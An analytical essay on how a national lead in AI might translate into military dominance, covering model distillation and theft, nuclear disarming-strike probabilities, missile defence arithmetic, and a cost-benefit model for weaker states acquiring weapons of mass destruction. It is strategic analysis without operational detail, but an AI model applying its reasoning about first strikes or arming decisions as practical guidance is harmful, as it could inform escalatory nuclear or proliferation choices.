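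Over longer periods, the gap between open and closed models shows no steady trend. Open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, as *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* recounts. OpenAI introduced models that reason step by step in September 2024. The first highly capable open one followed within four months but did not fully catch up. Stanford HAI (2026) found that the best closed model's lead in a public ranking by human voters had grown from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, are more impressed by recent open models, which they think can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's revenue.

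These figures probably understate the leader's advantage, because they compare released models and companies use their best models internally first. METR found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump. If a follower is four months behind the released models and the leader is using something three months newer, the real lag is seven months. With a doubling every month, that would raise the ratio from 16 to 128.

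Distillation helps a follower catch up cheaply, but the follower can copy only models that the leader sells access to or releases. Because distillation transfers abilities the leader already has, a follower that relies on it cannot easily overtake the leader.

Theft could eliminate another state's lag behind the leader, at least briefly. A trained model is a set of files, and a state that stole them would immediately have the leader's current system, even if it was unreleased. To keep up after that, the state would have to use the stolen model to do AI research, and its supply of chips would limit how much research it could do. China has about a fifth of the computing capacity of the United States, and most states have almost none, so theft could help China a great deal but would help Indonesia or Nigeria much less. States with few chips could still run a stolen model for other purposes,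 which might be enough for a state that wanted only to do harm.

### How a leader could close these channels

A leader that feared imitation could keep its best models to itself, watch for customers distilling them, and guard its files and research methods more closely. Anthropic has already begun to do some of this. It said its redactions to METR's report removed information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, wrote that publishing what drove its progress risked "handing out a roadmap", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The American order of June 2026 showed that a government can cut off foreign users within hours.

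Secrecy is expensive, however. Companies pay for chips partly by selling access to their models, and a company that stopped selling access would need another source of money. A government could provide it, but would have to spend a very large amount. Ideas also spread when researchers change jobs. The United States cannot stop Chinese companies from releasing open models, and the strongest open model on Epoch's cyber index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, is Chinese.

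That gives states outside the supply chain a second source of AI, but they could lose it. A Chinese company might stop releasing models once they were good enough to matter militarily, or its government might forbid their release. The channels are most likely to close when the stakes are highest, so today's short lag is weak evidence of how long the lag would be if AI progress sped up rapidly.

### Slow adoption

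Some researchers expect AI's effects to arrive slowly however good the models become. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", meaning that it will spread through economies over decades, as electricity did. Firms have to reorganise their work, regulators have to approve new uses, and people have to learn what the systems do badly. On this view, a few months' lead in models matters little because everyone is still learning to use the previous generation.

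Cunningham and colleagues cite some evidence for this from a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three.

The objection is strong against the idea that the leader's whole economy would quickly pull away, but weaker against the feedback loop, which needs rapid adoption only inside a few AI companies. These companies have adopted AI quickly. At OpenAI, the typical researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a chart that Willison (2026) reproduces. Spending doesn't measure progress, but these companies clearly won't take decades to change. A military could also adopt AI faster than ordinary firms if its government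 thought the country's survival was at stake.

### Factories and robots

Another view is that the decisive lead belongs to the state that can build the most chips, power stations, robots and weapons, because factories cannot be copied the way software can. Better AI would matter mainly because it could design and run the factories. If robots could build more robots and the factories that make them, physical production would have a feedback loop of its own.

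Cunningham and colleagues model a related loop, in which more capable AI raises output, the extra output pays for more chips and data, and these make AI more capable still. They expect this loop to be slower than the one in software. Local opposition can also slow it. American developers cancelled at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after residents opposed them.

A given delay matters less when growth is slower. If a leader's industrial capacity doubled every two years, it would have only about 1.2 times the capacity of a follower six months behind. But the follower could not download the missing capacity or distil it from the leader's products, and even with stolen designs it would still have to build everything. An industrial lead would therefore grow more slowly but be much harder for a rival to close.

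This view also changes who the leader might be. The United States has most of the computing power, but China is the world's largest manufacturer, and it might turn slightly weaker AI into more robots and weapons. A contest between two powers with different strengths is less likely to give either one a decisive advantage. That makes less difference to a state with little industry and no leading AI, because it would fall behind both.

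## Could an AI lead overcome other states' armed forces and nuclear deterrents?

A large lead in AI would probably let a superpower defeat the armed forces of almost any state without nuclear weapons. Superpowers can often do this already, so AI would mainly make such a war cheaper. Disarming a nuclear state is much harder, because even a few surviving weapons could destroy cities. An attacker's chances depend heavily on how many weapons it has to find and whether the defender keeps getting better at protecting them.

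### States without nuclear weapons

In the Perry World House collection, the political scientist James Fearon singles out two ways very advanced AI could strengthen conventional forces. It could find targets faster and aim ordinary weapons more accurately. It could also help an attacker break into the computer systems the defender uses to communicate and follow the battle. If the leading state could do this while keeping intruders out of its own systems, its forces might become far more powerful, at least for a while. Fearon does not know whether that is realistic.

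If both sides have advanced AI, Fearon expects defenders to gain more than attackers. Attackers have to cross open ground to take territory, which exposes them to drones and better-aimed fire. Each side would also worry that the other had broken into its systems, so it might hesitate to start a complicated operation. These effects would protect a state with much weaker AI less, because the leading state would see the battlefield better in both attack and defence and would have less reason to distrust its own systems.

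Subnuclear dominance, the ability to subdue opponents without disabling anyone's nuclear deterrent, need not involve an invasion. Choussat's *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a leader that builds overwhelming conventional forces and then demands one concession at a time, while automated attacks that nobody can trace with certainty weaken the other state's industry and military research. The scenario involves nuclear rivals, and the difficulty is that nobody knows which demand would provoke a nuclear response. The leader wouldn't have to worry about that against a state with no nuclear weapons.

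Choussat also considers persuasion. A leader with superhuman AI might manipulate foreign officials or flood a country with personalised propaganda. Officials could protect themselves by asking their own AI systems to check the arguments, but a state that had to rent its AI from the leader could hardly rely on that protection. Fearon thinks it fanciful that AI could quickly bring most of a population to one view, and expects more distrust and division instead. Such division could still leave a government too weak to resist pressure.

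Most non-nuclear states could not stop a determined American attack today. They are safe mainly because the United States has no reason to attack them and because a war would bring deaths, expense and a loss of political support. AI could reduce all three. Senior national security figures interviewed for *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI study (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), warned that AI might make war politically easier and make "riskless warfare" seem normal. If machines replaced most soldiers, a government could fight wars that its voters would not tolerate now. For a weak state, this may matter more than any increase in the AI leader's chance of winning.

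Winning battles would not necessarily give the leader control of a country, as the United States found in Vietnam and Afghanistan. But an occupier with AI might not face the same difficulties. The people Pruet and colleagues interviewed feared that authoritarian governments would use AI for pervasive surveillance and to suppress dissent, and an occupying army could use the same tools.

### From research to forces

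A leader whose AI designed better weapons would still have to build them, test them and train its forces to use them. Fearon points out that even a brilliant plan for drone swarms would require factories and thousands of small decisions by people who disagree and know different things. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on armed forces depends mostly on how well they absorb it. Iskander Rehman, a defence analyst writing for the Modern War Institute, cites the scholar Jeffrey Ding's finding that a state's ability to absorb technologies with many uses often matters more than its ability to invent them.

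Suppose a new weapon takes ten years to reach the armed forces, with four spent on design and six on testing, production and training. If AI makes design ten times faster, the total falls to 6.4 years, and even instant design would leave six. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process can save no more time than that part took. To field weapons sooner, the leading state would have to shorten the other stages too, perhaps with better simulations and more automated factories.

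Cyberattack is the main exception, because a new way into a foreign network doesn't have to be manufactured, and the leading state could use it soon after finding it. A lead in AI would probably show up first in cyber operations, then in the software of existing weapons, and only later in large numbers of new weapons.

The delay helps a defender only if the defender can use the time. A newcomer would probably need more than a decade to build an AI supply chain, so six years would be too short to catch up. The leader would also start from a strong position. According to Pruet and colleagues, the United States spent about $78 billion on military research in 2016, more than seven times the combined total of all other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

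### What a disarming attack must achieve

Nuclear weapons allow a state to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. As Fearon explains, this means a state's ability to defend itself no longer depends on its size. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. A state leading in AI, with excellent drones and an enormous economy, would have the same problem unless it could first destroy its opponent's nuclear weapons or reliably stop them.

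The larger nuclear powers make this difficult by spreading their weapons among silos, mobile launchers, submarines and bombers. The table lists an attacker's main tasks and the defender's possible responses. It draws on Pimpale, who thinks AI could make these tasks achievable, and takes most of the responses from Fearon, Choussat and Rehman.

| Task | Why it is hard now | How AI might help | How the defender could respond |
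|---|---|---|---|
| Find submarines | They hide in a vast ocean | Satellites and underwater drones that search continuously | Decoys, more submarines at sea |
| Find mobile launchers | They disperse when a state is on alert | Constant satellite coverage, automatic analysis of images | Tunnels, decoys, earlier dispersal |
| Destroy silos | They withstand all but near-direct hits, and their missiles can launch quickly | More accurate, faster-arriving weapons | More silos, launch on warning |
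| Disrupt command | Many people and backup links can pass on an order | Faster discovery of software flaws | Isolated systems, more backups |
| Intercept what is left | Interceptors are expensive, and decoys fool them | Far cheaper interceptors in large numbers | More missiles, weapons that missile defences do not cover |

The attacker also has to do almost everything at once. If it destroyed the silos but took a day to find the submarines, their crews would have time to retaliate.

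According to the longer version of Pimpale's argument, a surprise attack would be the easiest kind. In peacetime, most weapons sit at bases whose locations are known, and only some of the submarines are at sea. The attacker would mainly need to find those few submarines and hit everything else before the defender's leaders could decide what was happening. In a crisis, launchers and submarines would already have left their bases. A state with an AI lead is therefore more likely to have this option in peacetime, when it has the least obvious reason to use it.

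American planners have believed before that they were close to such a capability. Pimpale describes a secret 1983 government study which found that, on generous assumptions, a new missile might let the United States destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The US Navy could also track almost all Soviet missile submarines. The United States did not attack. Destroying 99% of the silos would have left 14, and missiles of that period could carry several warheads each.

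### How a lead in AI could make it feasible

Pimpale argues that disarming attacks have been impractical because of their cost, not because they are physically impossible. Satellites that watch the whole ocean, or tens of thousands of interceptors in space, would use known technology. Pimpale thinks AI-assisted research and development could make military hardware ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. The AI would have to do most of the engineering and administrative work that now makes such systems expensive, but it would not have to be superintelligent.

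The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of an extra weapon with the price of neutralising it. In an illustrative case, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the side with the missiles wins the spending race. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stays the same, the defender wins.

Pimpale supports the claim about savings with the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development took 28–48% of their spending, and administration and sales took 21–22%. The remaining 31–51% was the direct cost of what they sold, including technicians, materials and parts. Even if AI made everything else free, a tenfold saving would require these production costs to fall by two-thirds to four-fifths. Pimpale argues that they could fall too, because the parts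 are expensive for the same reasons as the finished product. A sensor that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost over $100,000, although its materials may cost only a few thousand. Large savings therefore seem plausible, but tenfold looks optimistic.

The assumption that the defender's costs would stay the same is also doubtful. It cannot hold for China, which has its own AI industry. Russia has almost none, and Pimpale expects its armed forces to use open models several years out of date. But open models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only months. If that continued and Russia could find enough chips, its engineers would become more productive too, and the ratio might not shift against Russia.

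Pruet and colleagues use submarines to illustrate the problem, because three NATO countries and Russia rely on them for much of their nuclear deterrence. They imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before, so that by 2040 the field has made a century's worth of progress. The United States plans to build twelve new Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one first went to sea, sensing would be fifty years ahead of what its designers had expected it to face at the end of its service.

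The example shows how poorly a fast change could fit with navies' practice of planning weapons decades in advance, but it is not a forecast. Pruet and colleagues say that nobody can yet measure how much AI will accelerate science. AI has shown some promise in the search for materials that could make magnetic sensors more practical, but no breakthrough has been confirmed. Even with better materials, a navy would still have to make enormous numbers of sensors, put them in the ocean and maintain them.

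### The arithmetic of a complete success

Suppose that the attacker destroys each weapon with probability *p*, and that success against one makes success against another neither more nor less likely. The probability that it destroys all *n* weapons is

*p*^*n*.

A weapon here means a launcher or a submarine, which may carry many warheads.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | All of 10 | All of 50 | All of 200 |
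|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

In a 2025 interview with Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argue that even a first strike that was 95% effective would not change the stakes. Against 200 weapons, such a strike would leave an average of ten.

An attacker might accept less than complete success. If it could tolerate up to two of 200 weapons surviving, a 99% chance of destroying each one would give it a 68% chance of an acceptable result, compared with 13% if it had to destroy them all. With a 95% chance of destroying each one, its chance of an acceptable result would be only 0.2%. Choussat notes that a government's tolerance depends on how much it values what it could lose, so an authoritarian state might take a risk that a democracy would refuse.

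Missile defence makes a much bigger difference. If the attacker intercepts each surviving weapon with probability *q*, its overall chance of stopping any one weapon becomes

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

If *p* is 95% and *q* is 90%, the chance of stopping any one weapon is 99.5%, and the chance of stopping all 200 rises from 0.004% to 37%. If *q* is 99%, the chance of stopping all 200 is 90%. A defence that would be useless against a whole arsenal might therefore be good enough once only part of the arsenal is left. Pimpale thinks missile defence makes the whole plan workable.

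Existing defences are far from this level. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of success, according to Pimpale. If their failures were independent, six interceptors would have a 99% chance of stopping one warhead, so 44 would be enough for seven warheads.

Pimpale suggests adding about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, but most of them would be over the wrong part of the world at any moment. Choussat estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 to be confident of destroying a single North Korean missile soon after launch. At that rate, 100,000 could intercept about 60 missiles fired together from one area, and fewer if the missiles climbed faster. That might be enough to stop the missiles that survived a very successful first strike, but not to stop an intact arsenal.

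The same estimate weakens the argument from cost. A defender that adds one missile at the same site could force the leader to buy another 1,600 interceptors, which would cost $160 million even at $100,000 each. A real long-range missile costs more than Pimpale's illustrative $1 million, but the defender could still spend less than the leader.

### Weapons that share a weakness

The multiplication depends on independence, and nuclear weapons are not fully independent. All of them need someone to order their use. If an attacker could block every launch order, 200 weapons would be no safer than ten. Let *s* be the probability of such a common failure. The chance of preventing all retaliation is then

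*s* + (1 − *s*)*p*^*n*.

If *s* is 30% and *p* is 95%, the attacker's chance of success against 200 weapons rises from 0.004% to about 30%. Adding more weapons would hardly reduce it. A state that spent all its money on missiles and neglected its communications could have a poor deterrent even with a large arsenal.

An attacker would find it hard to keep *s* that large for long. Fearon expects an attack on command systems to have only a temporary effect, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications recovered. Choussat similarly thinks that killing leaders and cutting networks would delay retaliation by minutes or hours, because other people and links could take over. But a delay of hours would raise *p* by giving the attacker more time to hunt for weapons. Some states also have, or are considering, systems that would retaliate automatically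 if their leaders were killed.

Weapons can also be vulnerable together because they have the same design. A method that finds one submarine may find every submarine of that class. Suppose a new sensor has an even chance of working perfectly, so that the attacker destroys all 200 weapons, or working less well, so that it destroys 90%. The average is still 95%, but the chance of complete success is now 50%. Otherwise, about 20 weapons survive instead of the usual ten. Shared weaknesses make both very good and very bad outcomes more likely for the attacker, which would badly need to know beforehand which to expect.

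### A plan that nobody can test

A government can test its missiles and sensors separately, but it cannot rehearse a full disarming attack, so it cannot learn in advance how thousands of them would perform together against a real opponent trying to deceive it. To be 95% confident that a weapon fails less than 1% of the time, the attacker would need about 300 tests in a row without a failure, but it would have no tests of the attack as a whole. A leader who believed that *p*, the chance of destroying each enemy weapon, was 99% when it was 95% would think the chance of destroying all of 200 weapons was 13%, when it was almost zero.

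Fearon considers the lack of tests the main obstacle. An enormous number of steps would have to go right, and he does not see how any AI could reliably estimate the plan's chance of success. If an attack required 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance of working, the whole attack would succeed only about 37% of the time. Better AI could make the steps more reliable and find shortcuts, but it could not provide the missing tests.

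Fearon also cites Edward Geist, who argues that some of the necessary calculations may be impossible in practice, even for a superintelligence. An attacker would have to combine incomplete and misleading data from many sensors, and the difficulty grows very quickly with the number of targets and decoys. This objection is serious but not conclusive, because approximate solutions may be good enough even if exact ones are out of reach, and the attacker might avoid the hardest version of the problem by striking when most weapons were in port.

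Other sceptics reach similar conclusions. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, the two Carnegie Endowment researchers argue that undermining nuclear deterrence would be AI's most important effect on global security, but they think AI probably could not do it. Patell and Guest explain that a decisive advantage would require the leader to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a tolerable level, and that several demanding technical conditions would have to hold at the same time. They cite Coates, whose manuscript was still unpublished in February 2026, so outsiders cannot yet check its detailed argument.

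In a 2025 paper for the research organisation RAND, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd list five security problems that very advanced AI could cause. One is the sudden appearance of decisive "wonder weapons", which they present as a possibility for governments to plan for. Fearon replies that this is not likely enough to justify an intensive arms race or a preventive attack. He worries more about another problem on their list, the spread of highly destructive weapons to people who could not have made them before.

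The difficulty of testing matters less if the leading state never intends to attack. Pimpale points out that it might display its capability and demand that the weaker state give in. The weaker state can't test its deterrent either, and its leaders might lose confidence in it. But an open threat would also give them time and reason to improve their forces. A secret programme would give less warning, but the leading state would have to launch a nuclear attack to benefit from it.

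### Protecting existing arsenals

A nuclear state can buy more weapons or make the ones it has harder to destroy. If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each weapon, doubling an arsenal from 200 to 400 cuts the attacker's chance of destroying every weapon from 13% to 2%. Hiding the original 200 well enough to lower the attacker's chance against each to 95% cuts the chance of destroying them all to 0.004%. The state would need about 1,000 weapons to achieve the same result with numbers alone.

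Decoys are one way of doing this. Suppose a state has 200 launchers and builds four convincing decoys for each, so that the attacker sees 1,000 possible targets. An attacker with 600 warheads, about as many as China has, could aim at only 60% of them. If each warhead had a 95% chance of destroying its target, each real launcher would have a 57% chance of being destroyed, and about 86 would survive. The decoys must fool the attacker's sensors, though, and better AI might learn to distinguish them from real launchers.

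AI could also improve decoys. Rehman describes underwater drones that imitate the sound and movement of a missile submarine, and false images inserted into an enemy's satellite data. He sees AI as speeding up an old contest between hiding and finding, in which the advantage shifts back and forth and neither side can be sure who has it. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts Geist's idea of AI as a "fog of war machine" with the fear of a disarming strike. This uncertainty probably discourages a deliberate attack, but it could lead governments to assume the worst about each other.

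States can also make their command systems harder to attack. Fearon recommends isolating the critical parts more strictly from outside networks and using random codes on paper alongside strong encryption. These measures cost little compared with submarines. They would not help if the leading state's AI could manipulate or blackmail the people in the system, and Fearon concedes he has no answer to that. He adds that nuclear weapons might not be a government's biggest problem in such a world.

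A state that fears for its silos can plan to launch on warning, before the incoming weapons land, but a false alarm could then start a war. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how a Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American attack in 1983. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning to be an error and did not report it as an attack. The article mainly argues that states with more confidence in their ability to retaliate are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways in their nuclear forces. A rival's lead in AI could reduce that confidence long before it made a disarming attack possible.

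Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, reports that the United States, China and Russia are already seeking to upgrade their nuclear arsenals and deploy more weapons because each sees gaps in its deterrent. AI is only one of several reasons, but these efforts show that the three states respond when a rival improves its forces.

### Do deterrents only buy time?

Choussat agrees with sceptics that a disarming strike would be too uncertain to risk, and that missile defences would be expensive and slow to build. But Choussat argues that these obstacles only give the weaker state time. It can stay safe if it uses that time to develop its own AI and improve its deterrent. Otherwise, the leader will eventually overcome it through better technology and larger industry.

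The argument is strongest if progress is very fast. Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to build the means for a disarming attack. The US government estimates that its planned missile shield, Golden Dome, will take three years, which Choussat considers generous. A defender could build decoys, disperse its launchers or isolate its command systems in that time, but new submarines would take longer. Rapid progress could open what Rodriguez and her guests call "windows of vulnerability" before states had time to adapt.

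The leader would also have to counter each change the defender made before the defender made the next one. AI would help it find countermeasures, but it would often have to build hardware to cover the whole world, while the defender had to protect only its own forces. A defender might therefore remain safe while improving more slowly than the leader, provided it improved fast enough that the leader was never confident of success.

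In Choussat's other route, the leader could outgrow a rival until the rival's economy and political system gave way, as the Soviet Union's did, without having to defeat the rival's weapons. The Soviet comparison supports only part of this claim. It shows that a huge arsenal cannot hold a failing state together, but the arms race was only one cause of the collapse, and no foreign army took over the country. Russia inherited most of the weapons and can still deter an invasion. This is consistent with Fearon's argument that economic growth does not enable a leader to take territory from a nuclear state. A leader could gain a great deal of influence by outgrowing its rivals and still be unable to impose its will on everything.

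### States with large arsenals

China is the safest of the states that might face an American lead. Choussat estimates that it has about 600 warheads, far fewer than the United States or Russia, but it can use its own AI and industry to improve them. Choussat concludes that the United States probably could not disarm China. Russia has a larger and more varied arsenal but cannot keep pace in AI. Its weapons would probably protect it from conquest for many years, although its influence could shrink as other economies grew.

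The United States would be in a similar position if China took the lead. It has a large arsenal and a strong AI industry, so a Chinese lead of a few months would be unlikely to threaten the US deterrent.

### States with small arsenals

Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have fewer weapons and fewer ways of launching them, and Choussat considers them much easier to disarm. For a state that keeps only one submarine at sea, *n* in a surprise attack could be as low as one, and the attack's success would depend on finding that submarine.

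Even so, a small arsenal can deter an attacker that does not need to attack. If the leading state has a 95% chance of destroying each of ten weapons, there is a 40% chance that at least one survives, and roughly the same risk of losing a city. At 99%, the risk is about 10%. Few governments would accept either risk for a goal that was not vital. Fearon observes that Kim Jong Un probably cares more about staying in power than any outside government cares about removing him, so his threats are easier to believe.

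Alliances also make a nuclear deterrent harder to overcome. As Pimpale notes, an attacker might have to disarm several NATO members together, which increases the number of weapons it has to find. North Korea has no such group of allies and depends on China for coal and food, so China can apply pressure that nuclear weapons do little to prevent. Small arsenals would probably go on deterring invasion if AI progress stayed gradual, but they are the most likely to fail if it became very fast.

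### States with no arsenal

These states have no nuclear deterrent of their own, so they would have to rely on the slowness of military production, the cost of occupation, the leader's restraint or the help of a nuclear ally. An ally's help is least useful if that ally is the leader. For example, the American guarantee could protect South Korea or the Netherlands if China were the leader, but not if the United States were.

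## Why would a state without an AI supply chain turn to asymmetric weapons?

A state that cannot build leading AI might want an asymmetric weapon because it could not rely on any promise the leading state made before becoming dominant. Research on why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off explains fairly well why such a state would be afraid, but it does less to show that weapons would be the best response. The chance that these weapons provoke an attack matters more than their costing less than an AI industry, which is the usual argument for them.

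### Why the leader's promises are not enough

War destroys people and wealth, so two states that could foresee its result would both do better to agree on roughly that result without fighting. Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why they sometimes fight anyway. One reason is that each side hides how strong or determined it is. Another is that a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength. This commitment problem can cause a war even if neither side has any secrets, because no court can hold the stronger state to its promise.

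Fearon stresses that the declining state fights because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. It also doesn't have to think the rival is unusually greedy, since almost any government would ask for better terms if it could get them.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the shift in power has to be. Suppose two states divide something worth 1 every year. A war would permanently destroy a share *d* of it, and the winner would keep the rest. The rising state would win with probability *p* if war came now and *p* + Δ if it came next year. By fighting now, the declining state can expect

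(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

a year. If it waits, it will have to concede as much as the rising state could get by fighting, which leaves it with

1 − (*p* + Δ)(1 − *d*).

When both states care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining state prefers to fight now if the first amount is larger than the second, which simplifies to

Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

For a shift in power to lead to war, the declining state must gain more by fighting before the shift instead of after it than the two states together would save by avoiding war. If war would destroy 20% of the value at stake, the rising state's chance of winning has to jump by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half, no shift is large enough.

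The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. With the same 20% loss, a 40-point shift in one year would pass the threshold, but the same shift spread evenly over eight years would not. Pruet and colleagues draw a similar distinction for AI. A state that falls behind gradually would lose more from a war than from coming second, but if its rival's advantage were abrupt and decisive, it might feel that it had to strike before it lost the chance.

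The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. Its author guesses that the only state to develop superintelligence would have a more than 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Other governments can normally punish a state that breaks a treaty by restricting trade or military cooperation, but a state with such an advantage could ignore these penalties. The author concludes that its rivals might have a strong self-interested case for going to war first.

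### From attacking to arming

That conclusion fits a strong rival better than a weak one. If a state already has a 95% chance of losing a war with the leader, its chance of winning can fall by only five percentage points, so it would gain almost nothing by attacking. Powell's condition would hold for such a state only if war destroyed less than about 5% of what was at stake.

It could still lose a great deal if AI made war cheaper for the leader. In the simplest version of Fearon's model, a state accepts a settlement without fighting if its share is at least

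*p* − *c*,

where *p* is its chance of winning and *c* is what the war would cost it, measured against the value of the prize. Suppose the leader would win with a probability of 95%, but the war would cost it 90% of what the prize is worth. It would settle for 5%. If AI cut the cost to 30%, the leader could insist on 65%, although its chance of winning had not changed at all. It could not credibly promise beforehand to go on settling for 5%.

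A weapon that can hurt the leader raises *c* again, perhaps to roughly its earlier level. A weak state could therefore arm itself out of the same fear that might lead a strong state to attack.

Powell also compares the destruction from war with the cost of deterrence. A state may prefer fighting once to paying for an expensive deterrent forever. President Eisenhower raised this possibility in 1953 when he considered the future cost of deterring the Soviet Union. In Powell's model, if attackers have no special advantage, at least one state prefers war when war would destroy less than the two sides together spend on arms. Powell uses this comparison to explain attacks, but it also implies that a cheap deterrent makes arming more attractive than fighting.

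Arming also creates a commitment problem. The leader can still attack with little harm to itself until the weapon is ready, and it knows its bargaining position will be worse after that. The weaker state can promise to use the weapon only for defence, but the leader has little more reason to trust that promise than the weaker state has to trust the leader's promises.

### Who makes the claim

Most direct statements of this claim come from informal online discussion. In its simplest form, the claim is that middle powers, states other than the United States and China with substantial economic or military power, will feel strong pressure to acquire weapons of mass destruction. Powerful weapons and fail-deadly deterrents, which retaliate automatically if their owner is attacked or disabled, are probably much cheaper than an AI industry. They also let a government rely on itself, whereas joining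 a coalition would require it to give up some independence. The argument is plausible but very short, and it includes no cost figures.

Most published work starts from the same fear but reaches a different conclusion. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage the leader's AI projects. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* extends this even to Russia, though it gives Russia little chance of building superintelligent AI first. Patell and Guest mainly discuss the danger of preventive war, but add that frightened governments might develop AI recklessly to keep pace.

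Even the closest published statements do not fully make the claim. Forethought advises middle powers to maintain a nuclear second strike as leverage over the United States rather than for use. This is advice to keep existing forces, which few middle powers have, and it follows a longer list of ways to secure access to leading AI. Choussat mentions in *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* that a truly desperate state could resort to extreme fail-deadly weapons, but only as one of several difficulties for missile defence.

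None of these works identifies a government that has begun a weapons programme because of another state's lead in AI. There are also few close historical comparisons. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts in power "exceedingly rare". Even when leaders feared a rival's growth, that fear was seldom enough by itself to cause war. Fearon thinks Germany's worry about Russian power in 1914 made its leaders more willing to risk war, but doubts that it caused the war alone.

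The logic of the commitment problem is sound, and some historical evidence supports it as a contributing cause of war. The claim that it will lead states without an AI supply chain to acquire asymmetric weapons is almost entirely inference.

### Are the weapons cheaper?

Published figures allow a rough test of the claim about cost. The United States spent about $2 billion, or roughly $30 billion in today's money, on the Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons estimates that in 2024 North Korea spent about $0.6 billion on its existing arsenal, Pakistan $1.1 billion, France $6.9 billion and Britain $10.4 billion. The estimates for North Korea and Pakistan are especially uncertain because neither government publishes a nuclear budget.

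The table multiplies these amounts by twenty years and sets them beside the earlier estimates for AI infrastructure.

| What a state would pay for | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| An arsenal like North Korea's, for 20 years | $13 billion |
| An arsenal like Pakistan's, for 20 years | $22 billion |
| One advanced chipmaker and one gigawatt of data centres | At least $66 billion |
| An arsenal like France's, for 20 years | $140 billion |
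| An arsenal like Britain's, for 20 years | $210 billion |
| A full AI supply chain | Well over $500 billion |

The claim is right about a full supply chain, which costs more than any of these arsenals, but less clearly right about a smaller AI programme. Keeping a force like Britain's for twenty years costs about three times as much as building one chipmaker and one gigawatt of data centres, although the data centres would need new chips every few years. The cheapest arsenals are also the small ones that the leader could most easily destroy. A state whose deterrent had to survive a determined attack would probably have to pay for something closer to the British or French forces.

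Acquiring weapons of mass destruction also takes more than money. *AI and cheap weapons* points out that large technical, financial and logistical barriers, along with nonproliferation efforts, have kept today's weapons of mass destruction in the hands of a few states. A government that tried to overcome these barriers could face sanctions and lose allies, and a nuclear budget includes neither of these losses. An AI industry, by contrast, might earn back some of what it cost.

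If a state cannot build the full AI supply chain at any price, it may make more sense to compare an asymmetric weapon with the options the state does have. The British research institute Chatham House argues that middle powers can choose where to specialise, where to depend on others and when to cooperate. A weapon has to be better than those options, and better than doing nothing.

### When would arming be worth it?

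In a fuller version of the earlier insurance rule, arming is better than doing nothing if

*a* · *b* · *r* · *V* > *C* + *q* · *D*.

Here *a* is the chance that the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, *b* is the chance that the leader then uses it against this state, and *r* is the share of that risk the weapon removes. *V* is the value of the state's sovereignty. *C* is the cost of the programme, *q* is the chance that the programme provokes an attack, and *D* is the damage the attack would do.

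Suppose that *a* is 20%, *b* is 30% and *r* is 50%. Multiplying them gives 3%, so the weapon is worth 3% of *V*.

Nobody can price sovereignty exactly, but an invented example shows the scale. A state produces $400 billion a year and values its sovereignty, *V*, at ten years' output, or $4 trillion. The weapon is then worth $120 billion to it. A programme as expensive as Pakistan's would cost $22 billion over twenty years. If the programme has a 2% chance of provoking an attack that does damage worth half of *V*, the expected damage is $40 billion. The total cost is $62 billion, which is less than the weapon is worth, so the state should arm.

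The next table shows how far each input would have to move, with the others unchanged, before the answer reversed.

| Input | Value in the example | The state should not arm if it is |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, chance of a decisive advantage | 20% | Below about 10% |
| *b*, chance the leader uses it against this state | 30% | Below about 16% |
| *r*, share of the risk removed | 50% | Below about 26% |
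| *C*, cost of the programme | $22 billion | Above $80 billion |
| *q*, chance of provoking an attack | 2% | Above about 5% |
| *D*, damage from the attack | Half of *V* | Above about 1.2 times *V* |

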